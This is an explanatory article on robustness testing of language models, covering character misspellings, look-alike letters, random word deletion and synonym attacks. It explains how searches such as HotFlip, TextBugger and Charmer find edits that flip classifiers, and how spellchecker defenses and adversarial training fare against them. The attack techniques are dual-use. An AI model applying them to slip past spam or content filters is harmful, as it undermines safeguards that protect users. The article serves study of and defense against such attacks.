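# Visual and Semantic Text Perturbations in Robustness Testing: Character Edits, Word Deletions and Context-Aware Substitutions

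## What counts as a small change to a text

Robustness testing checks whether a language model still gives the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. The tester takes a text that the model handles correctly, makes a small change to its letters or words, called a perturbation, and runs the model again. Much of the research uses classification tasks, where each text has one correct label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review or "spam" or "not spam" for a message. Newer models still lose accuracy when their input is perturbed. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to changes in the prompt, found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy as models with downloadable weights.

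The correct label for the restaurant review "The food was not good" is "negative". Here are three ways to change the review. The sentence and its variants are illustrations, not model output.

| Change | Result | Fault | Characters edited | Is "negative" still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "godo" for "good" | The food was not godo | misspelling | 2 | yes |
| delete "was" | The food not good | grammatical error | 4 | yes |
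| "bad" for "good" | The food was not bad | change of meaning | 3 | no |

The misspelling and the deletion are context-blind edits because a program can make them without looking at the rest of the sentence. Replacing "good" with "bad" is a context-aware substitution, since a language model might propose "bad" as a word that fits after "not". The new sentence has no spelling or grammar errors, but it is faint praise, so a model that now answers "positive" is correct. Researchers say that such a perturbation lacks validity, meaning that the original label no longer holds. A fourth fault is unnatural wording. "The foodstuff was not good" has correct spelling and grammar and keeps the complaint, but hardly anyone would write it.

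### Why images are easier

This style of testing came from image recognition, where "small" has a plain meaning. A digital image is a grid of numbers, often stored with 8 bits each, so differences below 1/255 of the brightness range vanish in storage anyway. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted each number in a picture by .007, roughly the smallest step that the format can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. They computed the shift η as

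η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

where J is the error of a model with parameters θ on image x with correct label y, and ε is the permitted size. Each number moves by ε in whichever direction raises the error. Their explanation of why this works is simple arithmetic. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the shifts together move the output by εmn, while no single input moves by more than ε. With enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to one large change.

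No character lies a hundredth of the way from "g" to "h", so the smallest possible edit to a text replaces one whole character with another, and a reader can see the change. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, add that small edits easily alter a text's meaning: deleting a negation word reverses the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. An attacker wants an altered input x′ that changes the model's answer while staying as close as possible to the original x. For images, this closeness can be calculated from pixel values, but the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is not clear how to measure the distance between two sentences.

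Two different texts can look identical on a screen, because some characters have different encodings but the same appearance, and others are not displayed at all. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that messages altered in this way reached Android and iOS phones intact and looked the same on both. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source library of robustness tests, is therefore slightly too strong in stating that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same text. The claim does hold for anything an ordinary person types, so researchers have to decide what "small" should mean.

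### Looking alike and meaning alike

A change to a text can count as small if the new text looks like the original or if it has a similar meaning. TextAttack's documentation sorts methods by whether they are designed for visual or semantic similarity, and *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) makes the same distinction, using the terms visual and semantic imperceptibility.

Two texts are visually similar if they have nearly the same characters or look alike. The perturbed text is a few keystrokes from the original, and someone reading fast may not notice the change. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps and substitutes letters, while Pruthi and colleagues use keyboard typos. HotFlip uses the model's gradient to find a damaging letter change, and can often change the model's answer with a single flip. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaces letters with others of similar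 shape, which hardly troubles human readers. Visual similarity is usually measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The counts in the table above are Levenshtein distances.

Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning. Here the perturbed text may look quite different so long as it is a paraphrase. Most of these methods replace words with synonyms: TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues all do so. BAE and BERT-Attack take their replacements from BERT, a masked language model, that is, one trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The usual yardstick is a second neural network that converts each text into a list of numbers, p and q, and compares the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

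cos(p, q) = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σ pᵢ² · √Σ qᵢ²)

A filter then rejects any perturbation that scores below a chosen threshold. Morris observes that text is unusual because researchers commonly rely on another model to limit changes to it. That model can be wrong. For other kinds of data, researchers limit changes to images by pixel distance, to sound by decibels and to graphs by the number of altered edges, all of which anyone can compute and check.

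Edit distance and cosine similarity rank changes differently. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports both for a set of 3,500 sentence pairs. Typos changed 1.03 characters on average and synonyms 5.89, so typos are much the smaller change by edit distance, but they are the larger one by cosine similarity, at 0.775 against 0.828. Some of that gap probably arises because the network used to measure similarity can misinterpret a misspelled word that any reader would understand at once. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalog of 68 perturbations, avoided this problem by having a large language model judge whether 313 pairs meant the same. The model's judgments correlated with edit distance at only −0.37. Tran calls the two "nearly orthogonal". That overstates their independence, but the correlation is too weak for one to substitute for the other. In the restaurant review, for example, a limit of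 three edited characters would wrongly admit "The food was not bad" and exclude "The food not good".

Some methods also don't fit the labels neatly. TextBugger edits letters and swaps synonyms, and TextAttack lists it under both headings. Morpheus is listed under visual similarity, although it changes the inflection of words, which tends to produce grammatical errors rather than misspellings. HotFlip is listed there too, but *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library, lists the library's version of HotFlip as one that swaps whole words.

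Random word deletion fits neither definition well. Deleting "was" from the review visibly changes the text and breaks the grammar, so the result neither looks the same nor is a proper paraphrase, although everyone still understands it. Deleting "not" also removes three letters, but it turns the complaint into praise. A program that deletes at random cannot distinguish between the two. Of the 16 attacks in the library's paper, only input reduction works by deleting words, and the documentation lists it under neither heading. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) uses the same two categories and puts deletion under semantic similarity, among changes that keep a sentence coherent and its syntax correct. That description can fit a well-chosen deletion, but it fits a random one poorly.

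### Four requirements instead of one

A single notion of similarity is too coarse, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) replace it with four separate requirements in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They count an adversarial example as successful if it makes the model err and meets whichever of the four the situation calls for. They illustrate each requirement by spoiling Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in a different way.

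Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks the requirement on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the requirement on grammar, though the meaning survives. The character overlap requirement limits how many characters may differ, and a version that garbles "compare" and spells "summer's" as "5umm3r's" exceeds any reasonable limit. The last requirement, non-suspicion, is that the text must appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same as the original, but a reader who knows the period will suspect that someone has tampered with it.

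The requirements a change must meet depend on who is trying to fool whom. A plagiarist trying to evade a detector needs grammatical prose. If someone shares a pirated document with willing readers, the text can look suspicious, because the readers know it was altered and don't mind. What looks suspicious also depends on context, since a sentence that would pass in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

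Three of the requirements correspond to faults in the altered text: a change of meaning, a grammatical error, and wording that no person would produce. Overlap measures only the size of an edit. No requirement deals specifically with misspelling. Morris and colleagues record letter-editing methods as not meant to satisfy grammaticality, which puts "godo" in the same category as "The food not good". These two errors are worth separating because a spellchecker will flag "godo" but not "The food not good", where every word is spelled correctly.

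Preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its label, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Conversely, changing "The food was not good" to "The food was not fresh" alters the complaint, but both sentences are negative. In a robustness test, the label determines whether the model has erred, and researchers check meaning mostly because it is their best general proxy for the label.

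Morris and colleagues also tabulate which requirements each family of methods is supposed to satisfy. Synonym substitution is supposed to satisfy all four, and so is the insertion or removal of words, though the methods they have in mind involve careful word selection. Zhang and colleagues describe one such attack that removes only inessential adjectives and adverbs, and another that removes an adverb and then inserts a different word if the removal has damaged the grammar. Random deletion lacks these safeguards. Even synonym substitution does not always work as intended. When Morris and colleagues tested two synonym methods, the results often failed to meet the requirements.

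### Random and searched perturbations

Under any definition of "small", each text has a set of permitted versions, and the tester must choose which to use. Choosing at random gives an estimate of the average case, meaning how often the model answers correctly after a typical change. The tester can instead estimate the worst case by searching the set for a version that makes the model fail. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial example" for worst-case perturbations.

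Random edits and a search for harmful edits can give very different scores. Suppose a review has 100 permitted typos and the model errs on exactly one of them. A random draw finds the error one time in a hundred, while a search that tries every typo always finds it. Random testing is useful for measuring how a model handles accidental typos, but measuring how it handles persistent spammers requires a search. Real searches rarely try every edit, so even a searched score can overstate the model's robustness. Morris and colleagues found that a more thorough search produced more successful attacks under the same filters.

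Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise is a weak way to perturb images because its changes point in all directions and cancel out on average. A network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86 to 90% of their adversarial images, while one trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9%.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran a comparable test on text with six small language models. They picked positions at random and used the model's gradient to shortlist the 50 replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) likely to do the most damage at each. They tried the shortlisted tokens and kept the most damaging one if it raised the model's error. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions. They measured error by negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. For GPT-2, it was 3.92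 on clean text. At a 30% edit rate, random tokens raised it to 8.52 and searched tokens to 11.03. The searched edits did more harm in all six models, at both edit rates tested. Neither kind of replacement had to make sense, so the experiment isolates the effect of searching and does not test validity.

Random changes still deserve study, and their effects may not cancel out in text as they do in images. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) argues that random prompt changes that preserve meaning shift a model's expected outputs systematically, and that correcting for this shift recovers much of the lost performance. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. When Tran swapped easily confused words in exam questions, around fifty of each model's answers changed, but accuracy barely moved because the swaps corrected about as many answers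 as they made wrong.

### Attack success rate and accuracy under attack

Tests that search for a change that causes an error usually report one of two numbers, and TextAttack's documentation shows both for a single run. In that run, the library used DeepWordBug to attack a small neural network that classifies film reviews. Of the 200 reviews used, the network got 43 wrong before any attack, and the library skipped those. The search found a change that caused an error in 128 of the remaining 157 reviews and failed on the other 29.

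Attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the search succeeds: 128/157, or 81.5%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly and for which the search fails: 29/200, or 14.5%. Given the accuracy on clean text, here 157/200 or 78.5%, either number yields the other:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy = (78.5 − 14.5) / 78.5 = 81.5%

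Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank models differently when the models differ in clean accuracy. A worse classifier might get only 100 of the 200 reviews right before the attack and 29 right under attack. Its accuracy under attack would be the same 14.5%, but its attack success rate would be 71%, making it look more robust only because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

Neither formula accounts for validity. A search might change "The food was not good" to "The food was not bad", and the filter might accept the change. If the model then answers "positive", both formulas count a failure, even though the model has classified the new sentence correctly.

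## Character edits: misspelled words and look-alike letters

A program can misspell a word without using its meaning. It needs only a rule for changing characters and a way to choose where to apply it. Most tests draw on five rules, which the table illustrates with the word "good" from "The food was not good".

| Operation | "good" becomes | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| insert a letter | goxod | 1 |
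| delete a letter | god | 1 |
| swap two neighboring letters | godo | 2 |
| replace a letter with an adjacent key | gopd | 1 |
| replace a letter with a look-alike symbol | g0od | 1 |

A swap counts as two edits because Levenshtein distance has no operation for exchanging letters. DeepWordBug (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*) inserts and substitutes letters at random, turning "Computer" into "Comnputer" or "Computnr". Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, imitate typing errors by substituting only letters from neighboring keys. They edit only the inner letters of a word, and skip stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, also replace letters with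 look-alike characters, as in "fo0lish", and split words with a space, as in "f oolish".

VIPER, the program in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, makes only look-alike replacements. It replaces each character independently with probability p, drawing the replacement from up to 20 similar characters. One version finds similar characters by comparing 24-by-24-pixel pictures of them. Another uses official character names, so that "a" can become any character whose name includes "small letter a". The mildest version only adds an accent or similar mark to the letter.

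### When a misspelling is another word

Most character edits produce a string that no dictionary contains. They change the spelling but not the grammar. When "good" becomes "godo", for example, the misspelled word still stands where an adjective belongs. Gao and colleagues argue that an edit will very rarely produce another real word, because there are 26⁷ (about 8 billion) strings of seven letters and a model's dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words.

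That argument is reasonable for long words but fails for short ones, because many short English words differ by only one letter. Replacing one letter of "not" can give 75 strings, and at least 15 of them are ordinary words: cot, dot, got, hot, jot, lot, pot, rot, tot, net, nit, nut, nod, nor and now. A random substitution produces a real word about one time in five. Deleting a random letter from "good" gives "god" or "goo" three times in four.

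A character edit that accidentally produces another word can cause any of the other faults. Changing one letter of "The food was not good" can give "The food was now good", which has no spelling or grammar errors but means the opposite, so the label "negative" is no longer correct. It can also give "The food was hot good", which is ungrammatical and no longer a complaint.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows such cases in the output of several published attacks, on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The method of Pruthi and colleagues changed "Everyone really likes the newest benefits" to "Everyone really lies the newest benefits", and DeepWordBug changed "for the most part" to "for the most art". Most readers would guess the intended word in both, so the labels probably still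 hold. Charmer, the paper's own method, changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched". This label is harder to defend, because the edit removes the negation and a reader could fairly conclude that searching is possible. The model's answer changed in all three cases, so all three raise the attack success rate.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) guards against this by allowing a character change only if the new string is not in the model's vocabulary. Pruthi and colleagues' method does not edit short words, which protects "not". When Pruthi and colleagues had people check 50 altered reviews that had fooled a model, 48 had kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Character edits can clearly have high validity, but these restrictions are part of the reason.

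### How the search finds a damaging edit

DeepWordBug and TextBugger can both work without seeing inside the model, provided it reports how confident it is in each label. The basic search has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and record its confidence in the correct label.
2. Take out one word, run the model again, and record how far the confidence falls. Do this for every word.
3. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
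4. Misspell the top word, then the next, until the model's answer changes or the permitted number of edits runs out.

In TextBugger, the importance of word wⱼ in a text of m words is

C(wⱼ) = F(w₁, …, wₘ) − F(w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁, …, wₘ)

where F is the model's confidence in the correct label. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "The food was not good" is negative, and that this falls to 30% without "not", 80% without "good" and 94% without "was". The search would start with "not". This example also shows a risk in the method: the words that matter most to the model are often the ones that matter most to the meaning, so the search heads for the places where an accidental real word does the most harm to validity.

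For a long document, TextBugger first ranks the sentences. It then makes five versions of each important word, one of them a synonym, and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. The attack fails if the text's similarity score falls to the threshold of 0.8. DeepWordBug scores a word by replacing it with an "unknown" marker, or by feeding the model the text up to that word, or from that word onward, and measuring how much the word changes the output. It keeps editing until it reaches its limit on character edits.

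The ranking makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues allowed 30 character edits per text and averaged the results over eight datasets. For a network that reads whole words, misspelling randomly chosen words cut accuracy by 7% of its original value, while the best ranking cut it by 68%. For a network that reads characters, the figures were 11% and 49%. Thirty edits can alter most of a short text, though. The news stories in one of the datasets average 41 words, so at one edit per word the method can misspell nearly three-quarters of a story. TextBugger changed only 4.9% of the words in film reviews and succeeded 95.2% of the time against a simple linear classifier. Altering a random 10% of the words succeeded 2.7% of the time.

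HotFlip needs access to the model's weights, but it does not have to try each edit in turn. It uses the same kind of gradient as the image attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. Changing character a to character b moves the one from a's place to b's, so the estimated rise in the model's error J is

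∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every possible replacement at every position, whereas testing the replacements directly would take a separate run for each. Because the estimate is a linear approximation and edits can interact, HotFlip combines it with a beam search, which keeps the most promising partial sets of edits at each step and extends them. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten sets at each step. This search fooled a news classifier more than 90% of the time, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of a story about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

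### What a misspelling does inside the model

A model that reads whole words has a fixed dictionary and replaces everything outside it with the same "unknown" marker, so "godo", "goxod" and "gopd" are identical to it. This explains why Gao and colleagues found that the effect on their word-based network depended on which word was edited and little on the choice of operation.

Newer models use a subword tokenizer, which cuts unfamiliar strings into pieces from its vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer starts at the left of a word, takes the longest piece that matches, and repeats this on what remains. It keeps "good" whole because "good" is in its vocabulary, but it cuts "godo" into "god" and "o". The model then no longer receives the token for "good" and has to infer the intended word from "god", "o" and the rest of the sentence.

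Doubling one letter can make a sentence much harder for a language model to predict than reversing its meaning does. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to measure perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. "This film is good" scored 137, "This film is bad" scored 237, and "This film is goodd" scored 1,045.

Misspellings also cause problems for models that read individual characters instead of splitting words into pieces. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined how their character-based classifier represented misspelled words internally. In the examples they selected, a single edit moved a word's representation away from that of the original and toward those of unrelated words. The nearest neighbors of "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral", and those of "pas!t" included "pasture" and "pastor".

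Pruthi and colleagues found that such models handle misspellings worse than word-based ones, even though they still receive most of the misspelled word. The researchers tried every permitted edit on film reviews until the model erred, and for a second edit they built on the most damaging first one.

| What the model reads | Accuracy, no edits | After one edit | After two edits | Attack success rate, one edit |
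|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

The attack success rates are calculated from the accuracies using the formula given earlier. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so a single edit pushed BERT's accuracy below chance.

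Pruthi and colleagues explain the result by counting the attacker's options. Almost every misspelling of "beautiful" gives a word-based model the same unknown marker, so an attacker who has tried one has tried nearly all of them. A model that reads characters or pieces receives a different input each time, and one of those inputs may be bad enough. They call the share of distinct inputs sensitivity:

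S = average over texts of (number of distinct inputs the model receives / number of perturbations tried)

This also fits their finding that insertions and keyboard substitutions did more harm than swaps and deletions, since there are more ways to insert a letter than to remove one. But this explanation applies to edits chosen by search, so the table is a poor guide to how these models handle ordinary typos.

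Byte-level models avoid word pieces entirely. They read text as bytes, the numbers in which computers store characters, so "godo" differs from "good" only in the order of two numbers. Every character in every script has a byte code, so no look-alike falls outside the vocabulary. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) trained one such model, ByT5, to judge whether people could read words containing look-alikes. It scored 0.89 on F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1, while a model that received pictures of the same words scored 0.91. ByT5 had no information about the shapes of the letters, so it had probably learned from its training text which characters people use in place of others.

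That is encouraging, but encoding the resemblance between "0" and "o" does not make a classifier robust. A byte-level model avoids breaking misspelled words into subword fragments, but it still has high sensitivity because it receives each misspelling as a distinct input. The character-based networks in the table above had the same property and did badly, but they were small and trained on far less text than ByT5, so their results may not apply to it.

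### How well people read altered words

Readers usually give an altered text the same label as the original. Li and colleagues showed crowd workers 500 original texts and 500 TextBugger texts that had fooled a classifier. The workers labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. They also marked anything that looked wrong, catching 30.1% of the added changes and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a similar test on news stories with HotFlip's edits, and readers' median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

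People can easily undo look-alike letters. In the human test of VIPER, six annotators tried to type out the original sentences. Even when each character had an 80% chance of being replaced, they recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every condition. When VIPER only added accents, they reproduced 75% of sentences perfectly, slightly more than the 72.5% for unaltered text. But they got slightly more individual characters wrong in the accented text, possibly because more of those sentences happened to contain quotation marks, which the annotators tended to mistype.

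Accents therefore did not clearly make the text harder for these readers. Look-alikes chosen by image similarity were the hardest, since this method can turn "h" into "b" and can also change digits, and readers can rarely work out the original digits from context.

Those annotators could use the rest of the sentence, whereas Seth and colleagues tested single words, drawing replacements from about 12,000 characters in over 100 scripts. Annotators saw two altered versions of a hidden word and chose the more legible one, or said that both or neither were legible. At least two of three annotators agreed on 92.7% of the pairs, and all three on 49.1%. Legibility depended on more than the size of the change, so capping the number of edited characters is a crude way to keep text readable. A statistical model based only on how many letters had changed and how far the replacements were from the originals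 matched the researchers' own judgments just 56.7% of the time.

People may also be able to read a misspelled word but find it difficult. Several attack papers cite research on jumbled letters to justify editing only the inside of a word, an idea that a popular internet meme credited to Cambridge University. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, which studies language in Cambridge, answers the meme with "rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint", which is hard to read even though every word keeps its first and last letters.

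Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured the cost by tracking readers' eyes. The blog post *jumbled letters* lists the speeds they found:

| Position of the jumbled letters | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| none | 255 | – |
| middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| end of the word | 189 | 26% |
| start of the word | 163 | 36% |

Changing a word's inner letters therefore disrupts reading the least, though it still has some effect. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit adds that people often don't notice such misspellings.

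### Can a spelling corrector undo the edits?

If people can restore the intended words, perhaps a program can do so before the text reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recognizer to do this. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the inner letters, so swapping inner letters does not change the input. The recognizer uses the neighboring words to predict the intended word. When it cannot identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

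With the neutral word as the fallback, BERT's accuracy after one searched edit rose from 45.8% to 75.0%, and after two edits from 24.6% to 68.0%. Its accuracy on clean text fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. With After the Deadline, an open-source spellchecker, accuracy after one edit was 67.0%. The most accurate recognizer, the version with the larger backup vocabulary, got 6.9% of words wrong, against 10.6% for the version with the neutral word, but it protected BERT slightly less well, with 73.0% accuracy after one edit. Sensitivity may again explain this, because replacing every unidentified string with the same word leaves an attacker fewer distinct inputs to try.

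Li and colleagues tested a Microsoft spellchecker as a defense against TextBugger. Across five sentiment classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate on film reviews from 70–100% to 21–32%. Some of the remaining successes came from TextBugger's synonyms, which a spellchecker would probably leave alone because they are spelled correctly. The researchers appear to have corrected texts built against unprotected classifiers, so a search that took the spellchecker into account might have succeeded more often.

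Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran that harder test. They argue that correctors look effective because researchers evaluated them against an attacker restricted in five ways. The attacker could not edit a word twice, change its first character, change its last character, or edit words of fewer than four characters, and could use only lowercase English letters.

Charmer's search can work with or without these restrictions. It treats every character and every gap between characters as a possible place for an edit, which gives 2n + 1 positions in a text of n characters. It tries a space at each position, keeps the 20 positions where the model is most vulnerable, and tests every available character there. It then makes the most damaging edit and repeats the process, up to ten times for short texts. The researchers tested it on BERT behind two defenses: the recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues, and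 a "robust encoding" that replaces each word with a code for a cluster of words. The table gives the attack success rates on film reviews.

| Restrictions on the attacker | Word recognizer | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| all five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| all except the limit to lowercase letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| all except the protected first character | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| all except the protected last character | 93.9% | 71.7% |
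| all except the minimum word length | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| all except the ban on editing a word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

Dropping just one restriction took the robust encoding from near-perfect protection to almost none. The word recognizer did poorly even with all five restrictions in force. In the original test, it had 75.0% accuracy after one edit, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 15%, but Charmer could make up to ten edits and was not confined to neighboring keys.

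Some corrections did more damage than the edits. When a space replaced one letter of "charming", the recognizer changed the resulting "ch rming" to "cold running". The robust encoding turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". In both cases, the defense turned a misspelling that a reader could correct into a change of meaning.

The dispute is partly about which edits count as fair. Pruthi and colleagues wanted every word to remain readable, and the reading speeds support their rule on first and last letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reply that a sentence can lose a word and keep its overall meaning, which is enough to determine its sentiment label. That is often true, but "Got able to be searched" shows that the meaning can be lost when the missing word is "not". The limit to lowercase letters is harder to justify by readability, since a stray comma or space seldom hides a word. Both defenses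 depended on this restriction more than on any other.

The main alternative to correction is adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed texts. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) separates methods that build the perturbation into a particular model's training objective from those that train a general-purpose model on adversarial samples. Results vary widely. Pruthi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy after one edit only from 45.8% to 47.0%, because the training did not generalize to attacks on new words. Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new edits throughout training, which cut HotFlip's success rate from 98% to 69% and slightly reduced errors on clean text.

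Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's edits, which lowered the success rate of one-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3% but also lowered accuracy on clean text from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training did not protect against attacks that replace whole words, which succeeded about 95% of the time with or without it. Training on word replacements did not protect against character edits either. Those attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time, slightly more often than with no adversarial training.

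## Deleting, repeating and reordering words at random

A program can also damage a sentence without misspelling any words, by deleting, repeating or reordering them. If it picks the words at random, these edits are context-blind, like random typos. Deletions are harder to undo than typos, because a reader can usually recognize a misspelled word from its remaining letters but has to guess a deleted word from the rest of the sentence.

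Deleting a random word from an English sentence often breaks its grammar or changes its meaning. A verb needs a subject, and a singular noun usually needs an article. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning, and in the five-word sentence "The food was not good", deleting one word at random has a one in five chance of doing so.

| Deleted word | Result | Fault | Is "negative" still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
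| The | Food was not good | missing article | yes |
| food | The was not good | missing noun | probably |
| was | The food not good | missing verb | yes |
| not | The food was good | change of meaning | no |
| good | The food was not | unfinished sentence | unclear |

Deleting "the" from "The food was not good" gives "Food was not good", which could pass in a hurried online review. But the only deletion that leaves an ordinary complete sentence is that of "not", which reverses the label. A grammar checker would therefore accept the one clearly invalid version and flag most of the others.

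Deleting a word can also make the words around it wrong. *RMCW* (2026), a paper on hidden signals that mark text as AI-written, shows a news story with a fifth of its words deleted at random. The story now begins "Sunni militants the north-eastern Iraqi city of Erbil", with no verb to link the militants to the city. Further on, "a US official" has lost "US" and become "a official", which should be "an official".

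*Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* cites experiments by Staub and colleagues in which readers often didn't notice when a short word such as "of" or "to" was missing or repeated. When they missed the error, their eye movements showed no detectable disruption.

Repeating a word is usually the mildest of the three edits. "The food was was not good" looks like a typing error and is still a complaint. The exception is repeating "not", because "The food was not not good" could be either a typing error or a double negative that cancels the complaint.

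Reordering keeps all the words, and the five in the example can be arranged in 119 other orders. Most are ungrammatical, though a reader can often still tell that someone is complaining about food. Reordering is more likely to change the meaning of a sentence with two participants. Swapping the nouns in "The waiter insulted the customer" keeps the sentence grammatical but reverses who insulted whom. The damage also depends on the language. English and Chinese need a strict word order, while Hungarian, Japanese and Latin allow more freedom, as *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes.

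Researchers use these edits to train models as well as to test them. *EDA* (2019), a method for enlarging small training sets, includes swapping random words and deleting each word with probability p. The altered sentences keep their original labels. If p is 10%, deletion removes "not" from one in ten copies of "The food was not good", and the model trains on those copies with the wrong label. Karimi, Rossi and Prati argue in *AEDA* (2021) that deletion misleads the network by losing information, so they insert random punctuation marks instead.

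Researchers still use random deletion to test prompts. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) deletes 10% of the words in parts of a prompt to imitate incomplete or informal text. One result is "You are Assistant, a sentiment classification", which is missing the word "agent", a word an informal writer would be unlikely to leave out.

### Fourteen kinds of random edit on five tasks

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, measured how much random edits reduced the performance of four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo. They trained each model on clean text for five tasks, which were sorting questions by answer type, judging the sentiment of film reviews, finding names in news stories, scoring the similarity of two sentences, and choosing the sentence that answers a question.

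They then altered the test texts in fourteen ways. Five of the seven character edits inserted, deleted, replaced, swapped or repeated a letter. The other two changed capitalization and introduced misspellings from a Wikipedia list of common ones. The word edits were:

- deleting a word ("How much a ticket for the Titanic?")
- repeating a word
- reordering a few neighboring words ("What is the common most color eye?")
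- replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet database
- adding or removing a negation
- switching a verb between singular and plural
- switching a verb between present and past

Moradi and Samwald did not assume that deletion, synonym replacement or negation would preserve the label, so three annotators checked those samples by hand, at about a minute each. The annotators corrected the label where the meaning had changed and threw out samples that made no sense or fitted no label, until they had 200 for each task. For single deletions, they checked between 219 and 261 samples to reach 200, so they threw out 9–23%. With up to four deletions per text, they threw out 43–57%. The share of samples that kept their original label after deletion is probably lower than the share the annotators accepted, because the 200 can include relabeled samples.

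Moradi and Samwald also ran a study with 20 people, who saw each altered text beside the original. In the first part, each person judged 30 samples with character edits, repeated words or changed verbs. On average, 94% were understandable and kept their meaning. In the second part, each person judged 20 samples altered by deletion, synonym replacement, negation or reordering. Of these, 39% still made sense and kept the same label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

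The 49% covers all four operations together, and Moradi and Samwald give no separate figure for deletion. The figure for single deletions may well be higher, since the annotators kept 85% of those they checked. The negation edits probably account for much of the 12%, because they are meant to change the meaning. People who had not seen the originals would presumably have understood fewer of the texts in both parts.

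The table shows how one edit per text changed accuracy on film reviews. Losses are in percentage points, and the last three columns are calculated from the scores for each operation.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average loss, character edits | Average loss, word edits | Deletion | Repetition | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.2% | 17.4 | 11.0 | 18.5 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| RoBERTa | 94.0% | 18.4 | 11.5 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 16.5 |
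| XLNet | 93.1% | 17.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| ELMo | 87.6% | 11.2 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 7.0 | 21.7 |

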